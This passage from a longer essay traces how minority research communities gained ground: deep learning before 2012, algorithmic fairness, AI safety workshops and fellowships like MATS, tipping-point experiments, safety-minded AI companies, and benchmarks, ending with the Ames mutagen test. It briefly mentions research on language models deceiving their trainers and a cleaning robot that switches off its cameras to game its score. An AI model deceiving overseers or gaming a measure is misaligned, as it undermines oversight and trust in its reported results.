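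NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% if they had decided at random. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee. On 24 papers, the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. They agreed least on ethical review, where they had the least practice. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common.

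This noise helps a persistent minority. An author whose paper has a 25% chance at each of three conferences has a 58% chance of getting it into at least one. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing the variation entirely, because it may keep one type of paper from always being rejected. However, resubmitting helps much less when nearly all reviewers share the same prejudice, since each new committee makes the same mistake. Neither experiment compared popular topics with unpopular ones, so we don't know how common such shared prejudice is.

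### Neural networks before 2012

The people who built today's AI were once such a minority. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Neural networks were fashionable in the late 1980s, but by the mid-2000s many machine-learning researchers preferred kernel methods, which compare each new example with stored ones. Training a typical kernel method is a convex problem, so the algorithm is sure to find the lowest possible error. Training a network with many layers offers no such guarantee, because the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

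Corfield (2006), in *Back from NIPS 2006*, recorded an outsider's impression that neural networks "had had their day". He also noticed a revival, because researchers had just found a new way to train deep networks (those with many layers). *Deep Nets* (2018), a review of deep networks in computer vision, reports that papers on neural networks were sometimes hard to publish when the field was out of favour.

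In 2004, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to fund a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years, and its early members included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. The first summer school, held in Toronto in 2005, was an intensive week for 28 participants, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). *CIFAR Summer School brings together the next generation of AI researchers* (Bawagan, 2018) reports that, at the time, deep learning had not reached mainstream university courses and was not well represented at AI conferences. CIFAR published both accounts and has reason to emphasise its own role, but the programmes of the early schools support much of the story.

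CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lasted five days. Hinton taught a way to train deep networks, and Bengio spoke about "Deep Architectures for Baby AI". Vision scientists lectured on topics such as binocular rivalry, where each eye sees a different picture. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's and one of more than twenty other speakers, presented a network for modelling sequences. Five years later he was one of the three people behind the ImageNet result.

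In December 2007 the group held a meeting beside NIPS. There is only thin evidence for the story that it did so after the conference rejected a workshop on deep learning. The evidence is a reader's comment, under the blog post *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, asking why the organisers turned the proposal down. The explanation in the post itself is a surplus of interesting workshops. NIPS's *Neuro-Thursday* page advertised the "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting", from 2 to 5.30 pm on 6 December, with free entry and a free bus afterwards to Whistler, where the official workshops took place. Hinton also taught an official tutorial that year, NIPS's *Deep Belief Nets* (2007).

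Other groups had taken the same route. According to *NIPS outcome and MLOSS Workshop* (2008), researchers who wanted a workshop on open-source software did not get one in 2005, so they met a day early as a satellite, and NIPS accepted their workshop in 2006. The deep learning researchers were marginal at NIPS but not excluded. Their leaders were already professors who were well known in the field, which limits the comparison with safety researchers.

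*Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) divided research strategies into "defeatism", "denial" and "optimism", and adopted the last. Bengio and LeCun argued that a kernel method is in effect one layer of template matching. If a function has many ups and downs, as when the same object appears at different angles and in different light, such a method may need separate examples for nearly every variation. A deep network might need far fewer, because it can build complicated features out of simpler ones. In a talk the day after the satellite meeting, under the heading "Convex Shmonvex", LeCun (2007) complained that machine-learning theory had "essentially never moved beyond convex models". He said researchers in speech and handwriting recognition used non-convex models because they worked better.

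Within a few years the topic was on the official programme. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun helped to organise an ICML workshop on learning feature hierarchies in 2009, and NIPS held a workshop called *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning* in 2010. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a participant's blog post, lists the panel, which included the usual names and Jitendra Malik, a leading figure in computer vision, one of the communities that the group most needed to convince.

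### What the ImageNet result added

The meetings did not convince computer vision researchers. In 2012 most of them still designed the features their programs looked for in a picture by hand. The annual ImageNet challenge gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and scored their programs on new ones. The best error rate had been 25.8% (Dotan and Milli, 2019, *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*). In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cut it to 16.4%. By 2014 nearly all entries used deep learning.

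For *La revanche des neurones*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) interviewed a French vision researcher about the conference in Florence where Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room. The researcher recalled senior people objecting that the method would never work for other tasks. Somebody asked whether the model still recognised an image that had moved. Krizhevsky did not understand the question, so LeCun stood up at the back and answered it. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same. The interviewee thought the result had wrecked ten years of careful tuning. The dialogue may be embellished, since the recollection is anonymous and gives Krizhevsky's age as 17, when he was a graduate student. But the alarm it describes fits how quickly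 the other entrants changed their methods.

From 2004, CIFAR's programme of meetings gave a scattered group of researchers a reason to stay with an unfashionable idea and a place to train students in it. Eight years of meetings had not won over computer vision researchers, but the 2012 result did so in about two years. It came on a test that they had built and trusted, so they did not have to accept anything LeCun had said about convexity.

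It is harder to say whether the result depended on the meetings. Sutskever and Hinton came out of the CIFAR circle, which is some evidence that it did. But *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* stresses two things that the minority did not create: the ImageNet dataset and CUDA, the Nvidia software that let researchers run general calculations on graphics chips. A Swiss group outside CIFAR, led by Jürgen Schmidhuber, was already winning smaller image-recognition contests with neural networks on such chips in 2011. Without the meetings, somebody would probably still have had a similar success within a few years. The meetings may have affected who had it and how many trained people were ready to build on it.

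Dotan and Milli argue that deep learning did not win simply on the evidence, because its rise also changed how the field judged models. Researchers moved towards tests with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Before 2012, the computing power used for leading results doubled about every two years, and afterwards it doubled about every 3.4 months. By 2018, *Deep Nets* was reporting that it sometimes seemed hard to publish anything unrelated to neural networks. The argument explains well what the winners did after 2012, but it is less persuasive about the victory itself, since other people had set the rules of that year's contest.

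The safety community has built many of the same institutions, but it cannot expect quite the same results. Its main concern is systems that do not exist yet, so no research group can show in a contest that its methods lower the rate of catastrophe.

### Algorithmic fairness gets its own conference

Researchers on algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions treat groups of people unjustly, for example in hiring or policing. They went from a workshop to a separate conference in just over three years. Hardt and Barocas, in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, announced a one-day workshop (FAT/ML) at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014, citing a White House review of big data from earlier that year that had warned of harms beyond the loss of privacy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in her report on the workshop, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency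 in big data models* (2014), that she was "super excited that this workshop happened at all". As far as she knew, nobody had been working on these questions when she left her job in 2011 to study them.

The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. It expected over 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law (ACM FAccT, 2018). Its abbreviation was FAT\*, and Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* explains the asterisk as a wildcard, because the conference brought together several earlier workshops and had a broader scope than any of them. In 2019 it affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists. By 2020 it had separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, along with sessions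 for criticism of the field itself (*Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, 2020). It then took its present name, FAccT.

The main benefit of a separate venue was more suitable reviewers. At NIPS, a legal scholar's paper would have gone to three people trained to look for a new algorithm. Some technical work also fit poorly there. For example, a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in the *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* introduced no new way of training a model. They tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. The companies soon released versions with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women. So a paper could change products without first being accepted at a general conference, at least when the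 fault was embarrassing and fairly easy to fix.

The drawback was that people who did not care about fairness could now stay away. Dotan and Milli's paper, for example, calls for intervention in machine learning as a discipline, but it appeared at FAT\* in 2020, where the audience probably needed less persuading than the one at NeurIPS. A separate venue also gives reviewers at general conferences an easy excuse to reject fairness work, since they can say it belongs there.

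Still, the general conferences kept publishing work on fairness. In July 2018, five months after the first FAT\*, ICML gave one of its two best-paper awards to a study of how fairness rules affect disadvantaged groups over time. Moritz Hardt, who had co-organised the 2014 workshop, co-wrote it. Mathematical work on fairness could go to either kind of venue. Legal scholars, social scientists and critics of the field published mainly at FAccT. They had little influence at NIPS to lose, so the separate conference seems, on balance, to have been good for them. It is harder to tell whether it was good for the technical researchers, because nobody can know how much the general conferences would have changed if all the fairness researchers had stayed and argued.

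### Safety moves into the main programme

Safety researchers began at workshops too. In January 2015, MIRI researchers presented a paper on corrigibility at a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI, a large general AI conference. Corrigibility is the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2016, ICML and NIPS both held workshops under the uncontroversial title "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". NIPS held one on "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017. AAAI and ICLR each held a workshop with "safe" in its name in 2019, and NeurIPS held an ML Safety Workshop in 2022.

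Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It gained acceptance at mainstream conferences more easily because many people want such explanations for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. ICML was already hosting workshops on it in 2016. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch closest to the safety community, tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. It had workshops at ICML in July 2024 and at NeurIPS in 2025.

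NeurIPS's *Downloads 2025* (2025) lists 75 workshops, tutorials and invited talks. They include events on mechanistic interpretability, human-AI alignment and biosecurity safeguards for generative AI, but no title contains the word "safety". The subject may have grown too large for a single workshop. Something similar happened to deep learning, which had one workshop at NIPS in 2010 and at least seven at ICML in 2019, each on a narrower question. Alternatively, safety may still be a small part of what interests people at NeurIPS. We can't tell from titles alone, since a workshop on AI agents may contain several safety papers.

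The main calls for papers are better evidence that safety has moved into the mainstream conferences. In 2024 ICLR's list of subject areas included "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". A year later the label also included "alignment", placed first. NeurIPS had an area called "safety in machine learning" in 2024, and ICML listed alignment and safety separately in 2025. AAAI went further, with a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on AI alignment in 2025, which it kept for its January 2026 meeting in Singapore.

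Subject-area labels probably help less than they seem to. ICLR puts alignment in the same subject area as fairness and privacy, so a paper on whether models deceive their trainers may go to an expert on biased lending, who may not be sympathetic because safety and ethics researchers are divided. In the sum above, the subject area raises $p$, but not to 100%.

It's also unclear how much of this the workshops caused. They ran for about eight years while safety remained a minor interest at the general conferences. The new subject areas mostly came after ChatGPT, when organisers were receiving large numbers of submissions on the behaviour of language models and needed somewhere to categorise them. As with neural networks, the meetings kept a small group together, and an outside development then attracted many more researchers. The workshops deserve more credit for training people who could review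 those submissions than for the submissions themselves.

Most of the change is in which topics conferences accept. Adding a subject area changes a conference's rules only slightly, because it expands what authors may submit without adding requirements for those who write about something else. It has no direct effect on conduct, since a company can have a paper in the alignment track and, in the same week, release the model that the paper raises concerns about.

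The safety community also meets outside the official programmes. FAR.AI held an invitation-only Alignment Workshop in New Orleans in December 2023, just before NeurIPS opened in the same city. Like the deep learning meeting of 2007, it drew people who were travelling to the conference anyway.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Stuart Russell, has gone further and created a separate conference. The first took place in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, a few days before a government summit on AI there, and the association scheduled the second for three days at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in February 2026. IASEAI faces much the same trade-off as FAccT, but from a stronger position, because general conferences already accepted technical safety papers when it began. It is therefore most useful to people who work on law and policy, or who want safety and ethics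 researchers in the same room. The separate conference would become a disadvantage if technical researchers started sending their best work there instead of to ICML, where people who have never thought about safety might come across it.

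## Recruiting, training and hiring

A workshop can only gather people who already care about its subject. To increase their number, a small community can persuade established researchers to switch subjects or recruit people who haven't yet chosen one. An established researcher brings students, a laboratory and some influence over which papers are accepted. Newcomers have fewer habits to give up, but it may take ten years before any of them runs a conference.

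The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of Planck's idea in biomedicine. From a list of 12,935 elite academic life scientists, the economists picked out the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm collected other papers on closely related topics, and the economists treated each collection as a small subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields whose leading scientist had died with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. Subtracting the change in the second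 group from the change in the first removes trends that affected both.

After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and this increase grew until, after five years, it made up for the whole loss. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

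After a star biomedical scientist died, the people who moved into the field were mostly established scientists from other subfields, not the star's old rivals. Scientists publishing for the first time wrote only about 1% of the papers by people outside the star's circle. So Planck was right that a death can open up a field, but in biomedicine the new research did not come mainly from a new generation.

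The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Azoulay told the American Economic Association, in *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), that the finding should make powerful people more self-aware, because "the blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow".

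The economists warn against applying their numbers to sciences with a different structure, and AI is different because hundreds of people may work on one model. The newcomers also changed the direction of their subfields without overturning what was already known, which is less than the safety community wants. But the result suggests that a minority should recruit experienced people from neighbouring fields as well as students, and that many of these experienced people stay out because they expect a poor reception. A letter with famous signatures or a new subject area at a conference could change that expectation without the death of a leading researcher. Machine learning has also grown so fast that newcomers can outnumber established researchers who are still in their prime.

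### Economics lessons for judges

Measuring whether a course changes experienced professionals is hard, because the people who sign up usually like the subject already. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studies a course where this is less of a problem. From 1976 to 1998, the law professor Henry Manne's centre ran a two-week economics course for US federal judges, with money from businesses and conservative foundations. The judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families, and the lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. For about a decade the course had more applicants than places, and the centre admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck.

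Ash and colleagues compared how judges' decisions changed after the course with the decisions of colleagues who attended in other years. They also scored each written opinion on how close its language was to a set of terms such as "externalities" and "deterrence". After the course, judges' opinions moved towards this vocabulary by about 0.3 standard deviations, and by about half a standard deviation in the early years, when economic reasoning was still new to the courts. Appeal judges became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was smaller for drug crimes and not statistically significant. This fits the teaching, because Friedman often opened his lectures by arguing for drug legalisation.

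The result on agencies is less certain than it appears. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes had already begun to shift in the three years before they attended the course, so some of them may have applied because their views were changing. The method also captures only the first few years, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the same course. The effect on language seems to have faded later.

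Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges because it gave generalists a method they could use on almost any case, and because the lecturers had academic reputations to protect. The safety community had neither advantage in 2015. It could offer a list of problems, but it didn't have the backing of an established discipline.

Judges are also unusually free to act on a new idea, because they have jobs for life and do not need a manager's permission to rule differently. A machine-learning researcher who is convinced by a safety course still needs a supervisor or employer to agree, and then three reviewers. The judges also did not have to give anything up. Trial judges who had attended were, if anything, more likely to be promoted under Republican presidents. The study is therefore good evidence that two weeks of teaching can change the methods of experienced professionals, but weak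 evidence that teaching can get anyone to accept a loss, which a change in conduct requires.

### From a reading group to a job

The safety community has built a series of programmes that take people from an initial interest to a full-time job. People often start with a student group that reads and discusses papers for a few weeks, or with an online course such as those run by BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page lists fellowships, competitions and teaching materials for the same purpose. These programmes are cheap to run and require no commitment, so they probably do as much to find interested people as to train them.

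The next step is a few months of research under a mentor. The best-documented programme is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model removed those clearly below a minimum standard, and language models then graded the rest against written criteria. About 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, and about 120 (5.5% of all applicants) received offers.

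MATS graded applicants for experimental research on research skill (50% of the score), technical ability (35%) and soft skills (15%). It then multiplied the mark for research skill by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An excellent researcher from a distant field, such as biology, could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum total score. A mentor who has only twelve weeks may reasonably prefer someone who already knows the subject. But this penalty is in tension with Azoulay's finding about the value of outsiders, and with MATS's own aim of finding talent "that traditional pipelines might overlook".

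MATS will give fellows in its winter 2027 round a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food. It reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Some have founded organisations. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour. He says in MATS's publicity that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

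The 75% does not show how many of these people would have gone into safety anyway. Anyone chosen over eighteen other applicants is likely to be able and keen. In a 2025 survey of former fellows, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS points out that the respondents chose to answer and were mostly the more successful former fellows. MATS has ranked lists of applicants, so it could run a better test by comparing those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, much as Ash and colleagues did with a course that was full.

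Other programmes serve people with different backgrounds. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes three months of supervised research on AI policy, which some fellows used to enter a completely new field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces people working on topics including how the US government should evaluate the models it uses. Companies also recruit this way. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists, among its recent additions, a paid residency of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders. It is one of the few programmes aimed at the kind of person who moved into Azoulay's subfields.

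Some recruits take a doctorate before or after a fellowship. Naomi Saphra of Harvard told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that "academia is not hurting for students". These students also influence their professors. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe write that language-processing researchers embraced mechanistic interpretability partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Recruiting newcomers can therefore also convert established researchers, because a professor whose best applicants all want to study one topic has a strong reason to learn about it.

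After training, people go to AI companies, non-profits, universities or government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and many move between them. Paul Christiano, for example, went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Applicants far outnumber jobs and mentors. Pranjal Garg collected the projects on offer at MATS and three similar programmes in December 2026, after months of applying for work in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should work on. If so, about a hundred mentors at MATS strongly influence what the field will study, and a mistaken fashion among them could spread quickly.

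The most recent count of the whole workforce is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It estimates that about 600 people did technical safety research in 2025 and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy, counting two half-time workers as one person. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The totals are probably too low, because they include only the staff of known organisations and a reader objected that dozens of organisations were missing. The MATS programme moved to three rounds a year in 2026. If each round takes 120 fellows and 75% stay in the field, MATS would add 270 people a year, about a quarter of the estimated 2025 total.

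### How large a minority has to be

Estimates of how large a committed minority must be to get the rest of a group to adopt a new convention range from 10% to 40% of the group. Most come from computer models or from observing organisations, where researchers can't vary the minority's size. Centola, Becker and colleagues varied it in an online game for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018).

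In one experiment, researchers put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They won money if both typed the same name and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to keep typing a different name whatever happened.

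When this committed minority made up less than 25% of a group, it failed, and by the last round only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name. In all five groups where the minority made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

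A minority well below half can win because people judge by the partners they happen to have met. Suppose that everyone remembers their last 12 partners, which is close to what Centola and colleagues estimated from the players' behaviour, and uses whichever name most of those partners used. If a share $p$ of partners belongs to the committed minority, the chance that at least seven of the last 12 did is

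$$\sum_{k=7}^{12}\binom{12}{k}p^k(1-p)^{12-k}$$

This is 0.07% when $p$ is 15% and 1.4% when $p$ is 25%, about twenty times as much. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so a few chance switches can lead to many more.

The safety community makes up far less than a quarter of machine learning. Nobody has a good count of the field's researchers, but even if only 20,000 people wrote all the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025, 600 technical safety researchers would be 3% of them. Technical safety staff grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, and NeurIPS submissions grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025. At those rates, the safety community's share would take more than 30 years to grow from 3% to 25%.

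Yet about 8% of the papers that ICML and ICLR accepted in 2026 were about the safety of advanced AI. Either the count of safety researchers misses a lot of people or, more likely, people outside the safety community wrote many of these papers. A topic can spread this far without a quarter of the field behind it because researchers don't all have to adopt the same topic, as they would a convention. One can study deception in language models while a colleague studies protein folding.

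The naming game is a better model for methods, such as which test everyone reports, because researchers do gain from using the same methods as others. Even so, Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal number. Their players met at random and had equal standing, and nobody cared which name won. Researchers mostly deal with people in their own specialism, so a group that makes up 3% of machine learning may be a majority in one subject area or company, where it can change the norms without changing them elsewhere. Famous researchers also have more influence than others, which might lower the threshold, while attachment to existing habits would raise it.

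The comparison fails most badly for conduct. Once everyone in the game uses the new name, nobody can gain by going back to the old one. But if every AI company agreed to delay its models, each could profit by releasing one early, even if 90% of researchers favoured the delay. Recruiting can make such an agreement more popular, but the agreement would still need enforcement to be stable.

### Safety-minded founders and staff

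The safety community has been far better represented in a few AI companies than in the field as a whole, in some cases from the start. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and told an interviewer the next year that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and Demis Hassabis met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that MIRI helped run. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never made the board's membership public.

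OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, partly out of fear of what Google might do with DeepMind. Earlier that year, Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In 2021, Dario Amodei and several colleagues who disagreed with OpenAI's direction founded Anthropic, which now sells some of the most capable models.

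Critics, including some within the safety community, object that these people sped up the technology they feared. The record supports much of this. Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, which showed competitors how much language models improve with size. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following April Google had released a rival and announced it would merge its two AI laboratories to move faster. Young people who joined these companies to make AI safe also gave them talent and a reputation for responsibility.

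The usual reply is that others would have built the same systems slightly later and with less care. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017 without help from the safety community. Powerful language models were therefore probably coming anyway, but they might have come later, and a few years could matter a great deal to people who say they need more time. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make the same argument. Altman used it to justify competing with Google, and Anthropic's founders could use it to justify competing with OpenAI, so each new careful company gave the others one more competitor to worry about.

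Defenders of working at these companies can make a better argument based on access. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a good language model on a handful of graphics chips, but outsiders now depend on the companies for early access to the strongest models. Access inside the companies is uneven, however, and some employees told the outlet Transformer that they had little more access than academics. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to get permission to publish claims about how good AI would be than claims about its downsides.

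Safety-minded people inside a company may still have little influence over its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had not given safety as its reason, but the episode showed that legal control of a company gives a board little power if nearly all the staff side with the chief executive.

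In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, and several other safety researchers left that year. In October 2026, the company dismissed three more after a dispute over sensitive information. OpenAI continued to release new models after these departures.

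Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and let him keep the shares. His refusal led to a change in OpenAI's rules on what former staff may say, but this had no bearing on which models the company could release.

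People who found a company have more control over it than the people it hires do. Anthropic had finished a first version of its model Claude by the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back until March 2023, partly because it did not want to set off a race. Anthropic probably gave up an early lead with the public by waiting, which makes the delay one of the clearest sacrifices an AI company has made for safety. But it only delayed the race by a few months, because another company was almost as far along and did not choose to wait.

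## Benchmarks and shared tests

It takes years to train a researcher, and MATS can take only about 120 people at a time. A test can reach many more people, because once someone publishes the tasks and scoring rule, any student with a computer can try to beat the best score without meeting anyone in the safety community or sharing its concerns.

### How a score redirects research

Suppose a researcher worries that language models repeat common falsehoods. If the researcher writes 800 questions that people often get wrong and publishes the percentage that each model answers correctly, a doctoral student can work on raising that percentage. The worry alone would not have given the student anything to do. Reviewers can compare the result with earlier ones, so a gain of a few points may be enough for a paper, and another group can try to improve on it a month later.

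In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe a benchmark as both an implicit competition between developers and a diagnosis of what models can do, which can guide policy. The competition works best if scoring is cheap and quick, because researchers try many ideas and discard most of them. Having paid judges score every answer is slower, and two judges may disagree.

The test also needs enough questions to tell a real gain from luck. If a model would get a share $p$ of all questions of some type right, its score on a random sample of $n$ of them has a standard error of

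$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 4 percentage points on a test with 100 questions and 0.4 points on one with 10,000. A two-point gain on the shorter test could easily be luck.

Benchmarks become less useful over time because models eventually get nearly every question right, and their scores no longer show which model is better. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Questions also leak into training data, so a model may have memorised the answers.

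A benchmark can also be new, secret and precise but only weakly linked to the aim behind it. Researchers then improve the score without improving what it stands for, like the cleaning robot that switches off its cameras. Genetic toxicologists, who study how chemicals damage genes, have dealt with this problem for more than fifty years.

### The Environmental Mutagen Society

A mutagen is anything that causes changes in DNA. The geneticist Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays are mutagens, and in the 1940s Charlotte Auerbach and her colleagues found that chemicals related to mustard gas are too. In March 1950, Joshua Lederberg wrote to Muller that many common laboratory chemicals might threaten human heredity as much as radiation does, and suggested alerting the National Research Council. Lederberg (1997) recalls in *Some Early Stirrings (1950 ff.) of Concern About Environmental Mutagens*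 that Muller replied the next day. Muller thought the evidence was too weak. He also did not want research on mutations to become "a tail to the cancer kite", according to the historian Angela Creager in her chapter of *Making Mutations* (Campos and von Schwerin, 2010).

No organisation was devoted to this worry until 1969, when a small group of biologists founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. They mainly feared damage to germ cells (sperm and eggs), which parents would pass on to their children. *Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology*, written for the society's fortieth anniversary, describes the founders' primary goal as measuring the hereditary risk that substances in the environment posed to human populations.

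The sociologist Scott Frickel studied this group before he and Gross published their general theory of scientific movements. *Chemical consequences* (Frickel 2004) describes how the biologists used existing research networks, recruited scientists and politicians, and raised money. Their theory fits the case well, but this is weak support for it, because Frickel probably had the case in mind when he and Gross wrote it.

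The founders built services that other scientists could use. The Environmental Mutagen Information Center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory collected the scattered literature on which chemicals cause mutations. It began very small; in an oral history for NIH, a former employee named three colleagues and said "in the beginning that was it". The field soon had journals, international conferences and courses, and its scientists testified before government agencies. Allen (2005), reviewing Frickel's book, notes that the founders aimed their activism at their everyday research, where they could have the most effect.

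They still needed a practical way to test chemicals. One scientist told Frickel that there are only a few kinds of radiation but hundreds of thousands of chemicals. The standard cancer test exposed at least 50 mice, and sometimes 500, to a single substance. In the 1970s it took two years and could cost a quarter of a million dollars, as Creager explains in the podcast episode *The Ames Test* (Distillations, 2024). The US National Cancer Institute screened about 100 substances a year, so it would have needed about 630 years to test the roughly 63,000 then in common use.

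### How the Ames test works

Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, published a much faster method in 1973. He had been studying how *Salmonella* bacteria make histidine, which they need to grow, and had access to thousands of mutant strains that could not make it. His test uses these mutants to detect further mutations.

1. A technician mixes bacteria that cannot make histidine with the chemical and spreads them on a plate that contains almost none.
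2. Most of the bacteria soon stop growing. In a few, a new mutation happens to reverse the old one, so that they can make histidine again.
3. Each of these bacteria multiplies into a visible colony, and after about two days the technician counts the colonies.
4. The technician compares the count with that on a plate without the chemical, because some bacteria mutate back by themselves. If the count rises with the dose, the chemical is a mutagen.

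Ames chose four strains of bacteria because a mutation can damage a gene in different ways. In one strain, a single letter of the histidine gene was wrong. The other three had an extra or missing letter, which shifts the reading of everything after it because cells read genes three letters at a time. A chemical that swaps letters can repair the first type of damage but usually not the second. Ames also disabled one of the bacteria's systems for repairing DNA and weakened their outer coat so that large molecules could get in. He added an extract of rat or human liver because some chemicals become dangerous only after the liver has processed them.

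The test cost about $200 per chemical, less than a thousandth of the price of a mouse study. But the technique alone does not explain its success. By 1951 other geneticists had tested 31 chemicals on bacteria and found 19 to be mutagens, and in the late 1950s Wacław Szybalski's laboratory screened more than 400, mainly to find cancer drugs. Those screens did not change how industry tested its products. According to Creager, the later test did because by the 1970s biologists saw cancer as a result of damaged DNA, the public was worried about synthetic chemicals, and the new society and government institutes were looking for a test.

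Ames also made his test easy to adopt. He did not patent it, and he sent the strains to anyone who asked, including tobacco companies. The National Cancer Institute had refused him a grant to develop it because, as he put it, "they did not think bacteria could teach us much about cancer". The Atomic Energy Commission, which already funded research on radiation and genes, paid instead.

### From 200-dollar test to law

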